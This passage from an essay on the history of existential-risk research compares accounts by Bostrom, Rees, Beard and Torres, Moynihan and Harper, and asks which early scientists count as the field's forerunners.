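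Under this definition, a nuclear winter that killed 7 billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, but a world government that kept everyone alive and permanently stopped all progress would be. Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four types. The earlier scientists feared only the first, "bangs" (sudden extinction). The others are "crunches" (humanity survives but can never develop into something greater), "shrieks" (it develops into something greater, but in a narrow and undesirable form) and "whimpers" (a later civilisation slowly loses everything worth having).

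Judging whether something would curtail humanity's potential requires a view of what that potential is. Bostrom was a *transhumanist*, who hoped that people would use technology to move beyond their biological limits, and he counted never doing so as a disaster. Beard and Torres think this put many people off the field, since most people don't share the goal. The goal also creates a dilemma, because the technologies that would achieve it are among those most likely to cause a catastrophe.

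Rees, who had become Britain's Astronomer Royal, reached far more readers with *Our Final Century* (2003). He covered engineered diseases, terrorism, climate change and colliders, and gave civilisation about a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. People sometimes repeat this as an even chance of extinction, which is a much stronger claim. Beard and Torres say the figure has little scientific value but won the subject a lot of attention. Both points seem true. Rees didn't calculate the figure, and readers can't tell how much each threat contributes to it.

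Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Rees helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Specialists in different threats could now work alongside each other.

### Rival histories

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three waves. Bostrom's transhumanism shaped the first. The second came after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and brought in most of the money. Many of the movement's members hold that the number of people who could live in the future outweighs almost everything else. Researchers in the third wave share no single ethical outlook and no longer study risks one cause at a time. They study why societies are vulnerable as well as what might hit them. In 2018, for example, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge classified catastrophes by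 which vital system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why nobody stops it.

The scheme is useful, but the word "wave" makes the order look tidier than it was. World3 modelled failures spreading between food, industry and population thirty years before the first wave. Beard and Torres themselves warn that the waves aren't separate groups of people and that none replaced the one before.

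Moynihan's book *X-Risk* (2020) starts the history centuries before 2002, the date Beard and Torres use. It places the decisive change in the Enlightenment, when thinkers realised that the universe wouldn't replace humanity or care that it had gone. On this account, the physicists of the 1940s came late and supplied a mechanism for an idea that already existed. The two starting dates don't really conflict, because Moynihan traces the idea of human extinction, while Beard and Torres trace the profession that studies it.

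In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres presents the history as a series of abrupt changes in mood, each set off by a new way for people to die out, and distinguishes the harm of dying out from the supposed loss of having no more people afterwards. Moynihan and Torres disagree most about the purpose of the history. Moynihan, who is broadly sympathetic to the field, sees people gradually taking responsibility for their own future. Torres, who once worked in the field and became one of its fiercest critics, thinks its concern for trillions of possible people can excuse harm to actual ones. These commitments may affect how each interprets the history, but they don't affect the dates.

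In a more sceptical history, fears of extinction simply recur. The literary scholar Tyler Austin Harper argued in *The New York Times* in January 2024 that the alarm of the 2020s resembles that of the 1920s, when Winston Churchill published an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" Harper thinks such panics reveal a good deal about the anxieties of educated elites in unsettled times. He is right that alarm is a bad measure of danger. But a fear can return with better evidence. Aston in 1922 had only the energy content of hydrogen, and by 1955 there were hydrogen bombs. A list of past false alarms is also bound to look reassuring, because nobody would survive to record a correct warning of extinction.

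### Whether the early scientists were forerunners

In his paper, Bostrom calls the Trinity test the first man-made existential risk. He knew that the air could not have ignited, but he counted the test because, given what people understood at the time, there was some chance that it would. This is a reasonable way to define a risk, but it places Bethe and Teller's work in a category they had never heard of. Bethe would surely have objected, since he thought the matter settled in 1942.

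These scientists had different aims. Pauling was counting children with birth defects, Carson was defending birds and rivers as well as people, and Berg was afraid of making people ill. Muller cared about the health of distant generations rather than their number. None of them thought that a disaster killing 99 per cent of humanity was minor compared with one that killed everybody. Beard and Torres describe concerned scientists as believing that extinction was a real possibility and that scientists were responsible for how their work was used. That description fits Szilard and Sagan very well. It does not fit Samuel at all, and it fits Teller badly, since he raised the first alarm and then spent decades building the bombs.

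A fairer test of an early warning's place in the field's history is whether later researchers drew on it. They drew on Good's argument about machines that design better machines, Sagan's count of 500 trillion future people, and Hut and Rees's use of cosmic rays, so these three have a good claim to be called forerunners. Nobody seems to have built on Donahoe's letter about polywater or Cole's fears for the diatoms. Historians include these two because they resemble later work.
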